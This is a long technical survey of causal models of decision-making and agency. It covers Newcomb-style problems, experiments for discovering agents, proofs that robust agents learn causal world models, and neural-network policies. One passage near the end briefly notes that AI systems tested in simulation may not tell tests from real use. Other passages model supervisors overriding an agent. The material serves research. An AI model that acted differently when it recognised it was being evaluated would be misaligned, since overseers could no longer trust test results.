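Even with a perfect theory of logical causation, one could object that the functional agent answers the wrong question. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts people very well demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. The functional agent refuses, because people whose rule is to refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane, because the demand has already arrived and the agent can no longer avoid receiving it.

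In MacAskill's more extreme example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion times, expected the agent to take the right-hand box. The predictor has left a note stating that it expected this and put the bomb in the left-hand box, but the functional agent takes that box anyway and burns to death.

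Going left makes sense as a rule to anyone who would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to save $100, but as an act it means choosing certain death over paying $100. MacAskill thinks an agent who knows the outcome of every option should always take the best one, and that any decision theory that violates this is wrong.

One commenter pointed out that the original story doesn't specify what the predictor imagined the agent seeing. If it predicted what the agent would do on seeing no bomb, the functional agent can go left when it sees no bomb and right when it sees one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the problem so that the prediction is about an agent who sees the bomb. This restores the uncomfortable result, and the same change made the transparent boxes problem well defined.

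Demski replies that agents should judge a rule by its expected utility before any observations. Someone who objects after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational. A causal agent can agree that the rule was a good bet and still see no reason to follow it when nobody can benefit from it.

Both sides calculate correctly, and they agree that going left will kill the agent and that the rule of going left had the better prospects. In a mechanised graph, the first claim answers a query about $D$ given the observation, and the second answers a query about $\tilde{D}$ without it. The graph does not determine which answer should guide the agent.

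*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes using an ordinary decision theory to determine which acts are rational and a separate theory of commitment to determine what an agent would have done well to bind itself to in advance, rather than treating the two as rivals. MacAskill similarly suggests using causal decision theory to evaluate everything, including acts and dispositions, so that confessing can be the right act even though a cooperative disposition is the right one to have.

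Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that an agent who could bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he holds that the agent would later be carrying out a plan rather than deciding to one-box.

He also doubts that binding oneself to one-boxing is generally worthwhile. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who it predicts would two-box in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in this game. If the demon is right 99% of the time, would-be one-boxers get $11,000 on average and would-be two-boxers get $991,000. Somebody equally likely to face either game would get $500 more on average as a two-boxer.

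A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that life often rewards people for being trustworthy and seldom punishes them for it. The reply is sensible, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which predictors an agent is likely to meet. A mechanised graph would have to include every mechanism that responds to the rule, not just the predictor in the current problem.

### The decision theory as a variable

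Both critics complain that claims about which theory "does better" mean little without a way to measure it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, for instance through education, and wants the highest average utility. The proposed measure is $\mathbb{E}[U(d)]$, the average utility if everybody in the population followed theory $d$.

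Sjölander represents each agent's decision theory and beliefs as separate variables in a structural causal model, and the two together produce the action. He compares the decision-theory variable to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule, but a decision rule maps observations directly to actions. Separating theory from beliefs lets us ask what would happen if people kept their theory and learned something new.

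In his model of Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. The arrow represents an ordinary physical effect, such as the predictor noticing differences in eye movements or brain activity. The predictor can also use features such as age and education, which may influence people's decision theories.

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises if everybody switches from evidential to causal theory. Suppose that agents have correct beliefs and that evidential agents one-box. If $x$ is the small sum and $z$ the large one, causal theory then does better exactly when

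$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z}$$

With prizes of 1,000 dollars and a million dollars, the threshold for $\Delta$ is 0.001. If the predictor detects people's decision theories and is right 99% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.98, and people who follow evidential theory get 990,000 dollars on average, while those who follow causal theory get 11,000. If the predictor uses only age and education, $\Delta$ is zero, and people who follow causal theory get 1,000 dollars more. This holds even if the predictor has been right 99% of the time, because its predictions wouldn't change when people switched theories.

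Evidential agents also use the threshold $x/z$, but they compare it with a statistical association rather than the causal effect $\Delta$. They one-box if the probability of having faced a two-boxing prediction is more than $x/z$ higher among two-boxers than among one-boxers. An evidential population therefore loses money whenever age and education account for the whole association.

Theories that randomise can do slightly better than either. Suppose people two-box with probability $p$ and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability $p^2$. The best value of $p$ is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

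Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which agents maximise their own counterfactual utility instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking would make 60% of people better off and the rest worse off, by equal amounts. Causal agents, as Sjölander defines them, all smoke because that is best on average, while personal agents smoke only if it would make them better off. He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other if agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their actions. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when the predictor detects people's theories. Personal agents two-box, and they do no better than causal agents if the predictor treats both alike.

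The measure makes the dispute more precise, but it ranks theories by the effects of spreading them through a population. Schwarz grants that selfish functional agents often do better on average, but still thinks each of them should take both boxes. A policy-maker could agree with him about the act and still teach people to take one box.

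## Finding agents by changing mechanisms

In all the examples so far, the modeller knew in advance which variables were decisions and which agent made each one. Kenton and colleagues wanted to find this out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes agents as systems that act for reasons. The firm sets its price for a reason, whereas the rock that blocks a pipe is the right size by accident. Observing only what a system actually does may not distinguish the two. Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and others, something is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock could pass this test, and that a system with a single yes-or-no choice could fail it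 because its behaviour is too simple to describe any more briefly.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

The procedure starts from a list of object-level variables, a mechanism variable for each, and a way to measure and set all of them. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes $W$, and checks whether the distribution of $V$ changes. There is an arrow if it changes for at least one setting of the other variables. This works even when the arrows form cycles, because fixing the other variables blocks every indirect route from $W$ to $V$.

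The mouse keeps its footing on the ice with probability $p = 0.75$, and the cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 with $q$ fixed makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$. Lowering $q$ to 0.1 with $p$ fixed at 0.75 also makes it switch, which gives $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. Forcing the mouse to adopt a different policy changes neither $p$ nor $q$, so there are no arrows from $\tilde{D}$ to $\tilde{X}$ or $\tilde{U}$.

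The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten variables and only two values to try for each, observing every variable under all $2^9$ settings of the others takes 5,120 experiments. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods, most of which need further assumptions about the system.

### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To represent this difference, Kenton and colleagues mark some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

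1. $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ when the experimenter stops $W$ from affecting its children, the variables it directly influences.
2. $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ when the experimenter stops $V$ from affecting its own children.

The first condition identifies what the agent values for its own sake. The second is met only if $V$ adapts because of what it brings about. To stop a variable from affecting its children, the experimenter gives the children mechanisms that do not depend on their parents. The experimenter does this before the agent chooses a policy, so that the agent can take it into account.

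Setting $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes the cheese equally likely to be on either square, so the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ fails the first condition. The arrow $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ meets that condition automatically because $U$ has no children. Setting $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese either. The second condition therefore holds, and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ is terminal.

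A second algorithm turns these labels into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism and a utility if one leads out of it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point. For the mouse, the algorithm recovers the influence diagram that the example began with, in which one agent chooses $D$ to increase $U$.

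### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- After any change to the mechanisms, the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium.
- Each agent breaks ties between equally good rules in a fixed order.
- Only decisions have terminal edges leading into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.
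- Every decision affects some utility of the agent who makes it, every utility depends on some decision of its owner, an agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility.

The algorithms need the assumption about ties. At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the mouse is indifferent. If it happened to go right in the experiment with $q = 0.9$ and left in the one with $q = 0.1$, it would seem to respond to the cheese even though its choice had no effect. The arrow would then fail the second condition, and the algorithms would find no agent.

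The theorem assumes a game with rational players and shows that the experiments identify those players. It gives no guarantee for other systems. Kenton and colleagues say the procedure still finds an agent's decision under weaker conditions, but may also label other variables as decisions. These conditions are that the model must include the utility or a variable on the way to it, that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

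The last of the five assumptions excludes some important cases. If a robot assists a human and both have the same utility, the first algorithm finds the right arrows, but the second treats the human and the robot as a single agent. Another failure occurs when an agent's action affects only someone else's payoff. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff, and Bob's affects only Ann's. Ann might still choose her rule carefully, because Bob will respond to it, as a follower responds to a leader's commitment. But a best response holds Bob's rule fixed, so Ann has no reason to prefer one action over another, and the algorithm labels her choice as chance.

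### Converting a game graph back

A third algorithm converts a game graph into a mechanised graph. It gives each variable a mechanism and uses the d-separation test for subgame perfection to determine which arrows to draw into decision rules. An arrow from a utility's mechanism to a decision rule is terminal if the decision can affect that utility along a path that doesn't pass through another utility of the same agent.

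Converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph into a game graph and back can lose arrows. Kenton and colleagues prevent this by requiring every mechanism with an incoming arrow to also have an incoming terminal edge.

The recommender system rewarded for predicted clicks violates this requirement if its click predictor is trained on past clicks. Predicted clicks have no children in the graph, so the arrow into their mechanism fails the second condition for a terminal edge. The algorithm correctly does not classify predicted clicks as a decision, but the game graph then cannot represent the arrow.

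In 2021 Tom Everitt and others used the game graph to argue that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. That may be right if the predictor comes from a source other than past clicks, as they probably assumed. But the game graph is the same either way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decisions.

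In another of their examples, a human can override an agent's actions. An earlier diagram showed the agent's policy as if it were an event, with an arrow into it from the overridden action. A reader could think this means the agent sees the override before it chooses. In the mechanised graph, the arrow runs from the mechanism of the overridden action to the agent's decision rule.

Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 by taking a short cut and 6 by taking the main road. A supervisor stops it on the short cut with probability $r$, in which case it gains nothing. The short cut is worth $10(1-r)$ on average, so the best rule switches from the short cut to the main road when $r$ rises above 0.4. The robot responds to the supervisor's habits without knowing what the supervisor will do on any given trip.

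### Thermostats and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives less obvious answers for machines. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent.

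The same applies to a fixed policy that a computer learned by trial and error. It generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. People count as agents even without considering the process that produced them, because we can tell them what has changed.

Under this definition, a system that has stopped learning is usually not an agent while in use, which may seem strange. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about is inconvenient, but they argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A program with fixed code could still count as an agent if it could read a description of the altered heater and then operate it correctly, since it would then be adapting in the relevant sense.

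### The choice of variables

Whether a variable counts as a decision also depends on which other variables are in the model. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility and the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer.

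These descriptions are consistent. In the full model, the thermometer's mechanism describes how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. Without the blueprint, it describes which thermometers exist, and that depends on what designers were trying to achieve. So the procedure can only find agents relative to a choice of variables, and it doesn't include a way to choose them.

A related objection is that the modeller must divide the variables into events and mechanisms before the first experiment. Nothing in a physical system marks this division, and it can look arbitrary when, for example, a person changes a lifelong habit after one bad experience.

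Kenton and colleagues show how the division can arise from repetition. Suppose an algorithm repeatedly chooses between slot machines. In round 1 it chooses machine $X^1$ and wins $U^1$, and what happened affects its policy in round 2:

$$\tilde{U}^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde{X}^2$$

Leaving $X^1$ and $U^1$ out of the graph turns this route into a direct arrow $\tilde{U}^1 \to \tilde{X}^2$. Merging each mechanism's two copies then gives the arrow $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{X}$, where setting a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds and observing it means observing it in round 2. The arrow between mechanisms is therefore shorthand for learning from ordinary events.

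This answer works well for a mouse or a learning algorithm that faces the same situation many times. It works less well for someone who makes an important decision once, or who reconsiders their policy halfway through a round. In those cases the experimenter still has to decide what counts as the policy.

### Agents that want nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to a given utility function. A mechanism $\tilde{S}$ is an $(R, U)$-agent if, in every context, its function returns a policy that the rationality relation $R$ allows for the utility $U$. Under best response, every mechanism is an agent for some utility, because every policy maximises a constant $U$. The rock, for example, is an agent for a utility that is always 0. It is also an agent for a utility that is 1 if the rock has its actual size and 0 otherwise.

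As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, calling the rock an agent with a constant utility predicts nothing false, but it doesn't predict anything else either. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts $\tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{c}'$:

$$\Pr{}_{\tilde{c}}(S \mid \mathrm{Pa}_S) \neq \Pr{}_{\tilde{c}'}(S \mid \mathrm{Pa}_S)$$

where $\tilde{S}$ takes the value that its function returns in each context. The rock is the same size in every context, so it is a trivial agent. The mouse is non-trivial because it goes left when the cheese moves.

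The non-triviality condition doesn't completely solve the problem of constant utilities. The click predictor in the recommender system changes when people's reactions change. Any change is rational under a constant utility, so the predictor counts as a non-trivial agent even though it has no preference between outcomes. Kenton and colleagues' second condition for a terminal edge excludes the predictor, because it would change even if its predictions had no effect. A definition that uses the non-triviality condition should also require that the agent's behaviour can affect its utility.

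### Goals and observers

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a 2024 measure that rates a system as more goal-directed the better one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises some utility.

Variations on the mouse example show the difficulty. If there is no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, and we cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, whether the mouse is collecting black holes seems to depend on how we write the model.

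These cases are a problem for a test that looks at only one environment. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the experimenter can put the cheese back and move it around, and the mouse will respond but the stone won't. If every route ends in the black hole, the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, so there is no terminal edge.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to wait. An experimenter can separate two of these descriptions by finding a situation in which they imply different actions, for instance by offering the mouse olives. But some finer description always remains untested, and the model's variables limit which descriptions the experimenter can state.

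Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this could be due to the type of classifier, and the experiment doesn't rule out better ways of reading a network. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with no internal representation of cheese.

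They conclude that such a measure describes how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that it can be useful in suitable settings, and recommend studying agents in realistic simulations. Their conclusion is compatible with much of the causal definition. Whether the mouse changes direction when somebody moves the cheese doesn't depend on the observer, though what we call its goal depends partly on the variables we chose.

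### What an adaptable policy reveals

Kenton and colleagues change the world in known ways to find out whether a policy responds. We can also use a policy's responses to learn about the world. If a firm that maximises revenue charges 100, then $50/b = 100$, so we can infer, without seeing any sales, that customers' sensitivity $b$ is 0.5.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a general result of this kind. An agent makes one decision, and we know its utility function. Somebody then changes the environment and tells the agent how. Each change replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing or reversing it, and may do so only with some probability. If we know the optimal policy after every such change, then for almost all decision problems we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream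 of the utility, including those the agent never observes.

A simplified case shows how the method works. A doctor has to state whether a patient has a disease and gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The doctor has no test results, but knows that everybody on the ward has had a certain infection and that a treatment has since cured the disease with probability $r$. If the infection leads to the disease with probability $y$, the patient still has it with probability $(1-r)y$. The doctor should say "ill" if this is above one half, so the answer changes at

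$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{2y}$$

Suppose we raise $r$ gradually and the doctor's answer changes at $r = 0.375$. We can infer that $y = 0.8$. If we repeat this on a ward where nobody has had the infection and the answer changes at $\tfrac{1}{6}$, the probability there is 0.6, so the infection makes the disease more likely. We can also infer the direction of the arrow from the doctor's answers, because if the "infection" were really a symptom of the disease, giving it to people or preventing it would not move the point at which the answer changes.

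The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the utility under many disturbances, an agent must account for how the utility's parents affect it, then how their parents affect them, and so on upstream.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose our doctor's average score is up to 0.1 below the best possible. With $y = 0.8$, the answer could then change anywhere between $r = 0.3125$ and $r = 0.4375$, and our estimate of $y$ would be between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt show that for small losses the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss, although the model may lack weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small losses.

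The qualification "almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff fluctuates but never its average. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to such a variable. A more serious restriction is that the agent must handle changes to every variable in the environment. An agent that adapts to fewer changes probably reveals only part of the model.

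The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. This is true of a diagnosis but not of the mouse, whose choice affects its position. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and extends the result to sequences of decisions. It also gives conditions under which one adaptable agent reveals enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

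*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that is not told which environment it is in. The agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the environment must be in its memory.

### New goals in the same environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the full state of the environment and receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. From its policy one can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

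$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, we could ask the mouse to commit to slipping either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and then to try going right 100 times. A mouse that slips a quarter of the time should switch from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 25, so we can infer how slippery the ice is from the value of $k$ at which the mouse switches.

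The length of an agent's goals matters more here than how reliably it achieves them. An agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps still reveals every probability to within about 0.07. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

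An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose two features of the environment always change in the same time step, and one causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly from the probability of each joint change without knowing which feature is the cause. If someone starts to control one of the features separately, the agent needs to know which one causes the other.

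In both theorems, a policy "contains" a model in the sense that someone who knows the policy can calculate the model from it. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to randomise. When the agent can't see the full state, we may no longer be able to work out the environment's probabilities from its policy. Nayebi shows that the agent must still track the differences between histories that matter for the predictions the goals test.

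Even from a perfect policy for all these goals, we can work out the effects of interventions but not, in general, counterfactuals. For example, the mouse's best policies are the same whether one noise term or two determine its slips, so we can't use them to work out what would have happened if the mouse had gone the other way.

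## Policies given by neural networks

A neural network computes its output from its input and a list of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it. If a network makes an agent's decision, the natural parameter for that decision is the whole list of weights.

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) used an SCM for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The policy in their SCM is the function that produces actions from past observations and noise, and changing the policy is an intervention that replaces this function. They inferred the noise in the environment from recorded episodes, then computed how a different policy would have done in the same circumstances. Training took place outside the causal model. A mechanised SCM is supposed to include what determines the policy, which is harder when the policy is a list of weights.

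### A best policy that doesn't exist

Suppose the mouse's policy is a network with a single weight $w$, which can be any real number. The mouse chooses right with probability

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

This sigmoid function is strictly between 0 and 1. With the usual ice and cheese, the mouse's expected utility is $0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(w)$. This increases with $w$ and gets arbitrarily close to 0.7, but no weight achieves 0.7, so the mouse has no best response.

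Jørgensen and colleagues require a rationality relation to allow at least one policy in every context, so exact best response isn't a rationality relation for this mouse. Computing the best response numerically would hide this problem. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds $\sigma(w)$ to exactly 1 once $w$ is above about 37, so all weights above that point would count as best.

One remedy is to accept any policy whose expected utility is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the upper limit:

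$$\tilde{s} \in R^{\varepsilon}(\tilde{c}) \iff \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s},\,\tilde{c}}[U] \;\ge\; \sup_{\tilde{s}'} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}',\,\tilde{c}}[U] - \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then $0.4\,(1 - \sigma(w))$ must be at most $0.01$, so the mouse must go right with probability at least 0.975. This requires $w$ to be at least $\ln 39$, or about 3.66.

If expected utility has an upper limit, some policy meets this condition. However, the relation doesn't restrict the mouse when its options have nearly the same expected utility. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse keeps its footing only 50.5% of the time, going right is worth 0.504 and going left is worth 0.496. Both are within the margin, so the relation allows any weight.

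### Where training starts

We could instead model how the mouse learns. In gradient ascent, the weight changes at each step in proportion to the slope of the expected utility. With a step size of 1, the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.4\,\sigma(w_t)\,(1 - \sigma(w_t))$$

A mouse that starts at $w = 0$, and so goes right half the time, gets within 0.01 of the limit after about 115 steps. After 1,000 steps, $w$ is about 5.96.

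Now suppose somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time. We train this mouse for another 500 steps and a new mouse for 500 steps from $w = 0$.

| | Probability of going right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **New mouse** | 0.5% | 0.698 |
| **Previously trained mouse** | 99.5% | 0.302 |

The two mice have had the same 500 steps with the cheese on the left, but they do opposite things. The slope is almost zero where $\sigma(w)$ is close to 0 or 1, so the trained mouse changes very slowly at first. It needs about 1,100 steps to get within 0.01 of the new limit.

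A gradient-based response therefore depends on the starting weights and the amount of training as well as on the other mechanisms. Moving the cheese before training is a pre-policy intervention, but to predict its effect we need to know whether the developers will train a new network or continue training the old one.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a rationality relation could describe a gradient-based learning rule or require only local optimality. To describe a learning rule, the modeller can build the starting weight into the relation or include the results of all the starting weights that the developers might use. If the developers might use any number as the starting weight, the relation allows every policy, so it cannot be used to make predictions.

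Tests for local optimality also need care because they can accept bad policies. If we accept every weight where the slope is at most 0.001, we accept both $w = 6$ and $w = -6$, even though a mouse with $w = -6$ almost always goes the wrong way when the cheese is in its original place.

Starting weights also matter for the experiments that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents. These experiments assume that an agent never switches between equally good policies without a reason. When the mouse is equally likely to slip or keep its footing, the slope is zero, so the mouse keeps its starting weight wherever the cheese is. The assumption holds here if every mouse starts with the same weight. If the starting weights are random, two mice can differ even though nothing relevant has changed, so the experimenter has to compare distributions across many trained mice.

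### Different weights, same behaviour

The mouse's policy could again depend only on the product of two numbers. Here the numbers are weights $a$ and $b$, and the mouse goes right with probability $\sigma(ab)$. With weights $(2, 1)$ or $(4, 0.5)$, it goes right 88% of the time.

Larger networks have many more equivalent settings. In a common design, the network computes a layer of intermediate values, called hidden units, and then combines them. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights doesn't change the output. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders, so usually at least that many lists of weights give the same behaviour.

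"Make the mouse go right 88% of the time" therefore doesn't fully specify an intervention on the weights. The missing detail doesn't affect a single run after training, but it matters if training continues. A small training step raises the product $ab$ at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 5 for the first pair of weights and 16.25 for the second. The second mouse learns more than three times as fast, so two mice that behave identically now can behave differently after the same further training.

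In Hammond and colleagues' version of the formalism, the parameter is a conditional distribution, so these two mice have the same policy. I would use that version for questions about how a finished network behaves, and use weights as parameters if the model includes further training or someone who inspects the network. With weights as parameters, it makes sense to count distinct behaviours rather than solutions, because a single equilibrium in behaviour may correspond to infinitely many lists of weights.

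### One network, many decisions

A mechanised SCM has one mechanism variable for each object-level variable. But a network that plays a board game uses the same weights for every move, so nobody can change the weights for the tenth move alone.

The absent-minded driver, a problem from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, shows what difference this makes. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and continuing past both pays 1. If the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

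$$4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest at $c = \tfrac{2}{3}$, where it is $\tfrac{4}{3}$. With a separate rule for each exit, the driver would continue at the first, leave at the second and get 4.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* represents the driver with a single decision-rule node that has an arrow to each of the two decisions. Each arrow stands for an independent draw from the same distribution. The independence matters, because a driver who made one draw and repeated its result at the second exit could never leave there:

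| How the driver chooses | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **A separate rule for each exit** | 4 |
| **One rule, with a new draw at each exit** | 4/3 |
| **One rule, with a single draw for both exits** | 1 |

As described earlier, letting agents randomise once over complete plans restored equilibria that were lost because the agents were forgetful, but for the absent-minded driver it is the worst of the three arrangements.

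*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) uses a different graph, in which a single decision node stands for the driver's strategy and a chance node for each exit represents what the driver does there. This lets every variable have its own mechanism, but it makes the strategy an object-level event.

We can also test a policy by asking whether the driver would gain by changing one choice while following the policy on every other occasion. If we weight each exit by how often the driver reaches it, continuing is worth $(4 - 3c) + c = 4 - 2c$ and leaving is worth $4c$. These are equal at $c = \tfrac{2}{3}$, so the best shared policy passes this test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy that passes the test a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory.

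The best policy always passes, but worse ones can too. For example, suppose the agent who needs two switches up to win a prize uses one shared rule for both switches. Then the policy of never raising either switch also passes.

Finding the best policy for such problems is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Tewolde and colleagues therefore looked for CDT equilibria, the points to which gradient methods can converge. They tested regret matching, a family of algorithms that favours actions that would have done better so far, on 61 problems. It was consistently faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and reached payoffs at least as high. Some of the problems concern AI systems that developers test in simulation. If a system can't distinguish the test from real use, it has to use the same policy in both, as the driver does at both exits.

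Sharing weights across decisions doesn't by itself make an agent absent-minded. If a network receives the exit number as an input, it can continue at the first exit and leave at the second with probabilities as close to 1 as we like.

But a small network may not be able to treat every input separately. In the job market, suppose a graduate's chance of being hired is 0.3 higher than a non-graduate's. Going to university then raises a hard worker's expected payoff by 0.5 and lowers a lazy worker's by 0.5. A network that ignores temperament should send every worker to university if more than half are hard-working, and none if fewer than half are. The share of hard workers now affects the worker's policy. The test for subgame perfection rules out an arrow between the two because it assumes that the agent can choose its response to each observation separately.

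Several agents can share weights too. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma run the same network, which stays silent with probability $s$, with independent draws for the two twins. The expected sentence of each is

$$5 - 4s^2 \text{ years}$$

If training follows the slope of this expression, $s$ rises and the twins learn to stay silent. If the training rule instead credits each twin's prison sentence only to that twin's own action, it holds the other twin's behaviour fixed, as causal decision theory does, and the twins learn to confess. The payoffs and the network are the same in both cases, so the mechanised SCM needs to specify how training assigns credit as well as which decisions share weights.

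### Training as an arrow between mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues derived an arrow between mechanisms from two rounds of play on slot machines. The one-weight mouse lets us do the same calculation with numbers. In practice, the mouse doesn't know the slope of its expected utility and has only its own experience to learn from. A standard learning rule changes the weight after each run by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, U_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[D_t = \text{right}] - \sigma(w_t)\big)$$

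where $\eta$ is the step size and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the mouse chose right and 0 otherwise. If the mouse gets the cheese, the choice it made becomes more likely. If not, nothing changes.

The ice and the position of the cheese don't appear in this rule. They affect the weight only through what happens in each run. But the average change over many runs is

$$\eta\,(2p-1)(2q-1)\,\sigma(w_t)\,(1 - \sigma(w_t))$$

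which, for the usual $p$ and $q$, is $\eta$ times the gradient step in the earlier calculation. When the steps are small and numerous, the weight closely follows this average. We can then leave the individual runs out of the graph and draw arrows from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$, the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese, directly to $\tilde{D}$.

Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, makes this procedure more systematic. His first model describes learning step by step, with "update edges" from events to the mechanisms they change. He derives a second model from the first, in which relations between mechanism variables specify the possible states of the system after learning has settled down.

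When the steps are larger, chance can determine where learning ends. In one of Ånestrand's examples, a learner moves a probability up or down by 0.05 after each round, and stops adjusting it when it reaches 0 or 1. If our mouse learns this way, its probability of going right increases when it goes right and finds cheese, or goes left and finds none. With the original ice and cheese, this happens 70% of the time, whatever the current probability is.

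A mouse that starts at one half needs ten more moves in one direction than in the other to finish learning. The chance that it ends up always going left is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (7/3)^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}800}$$

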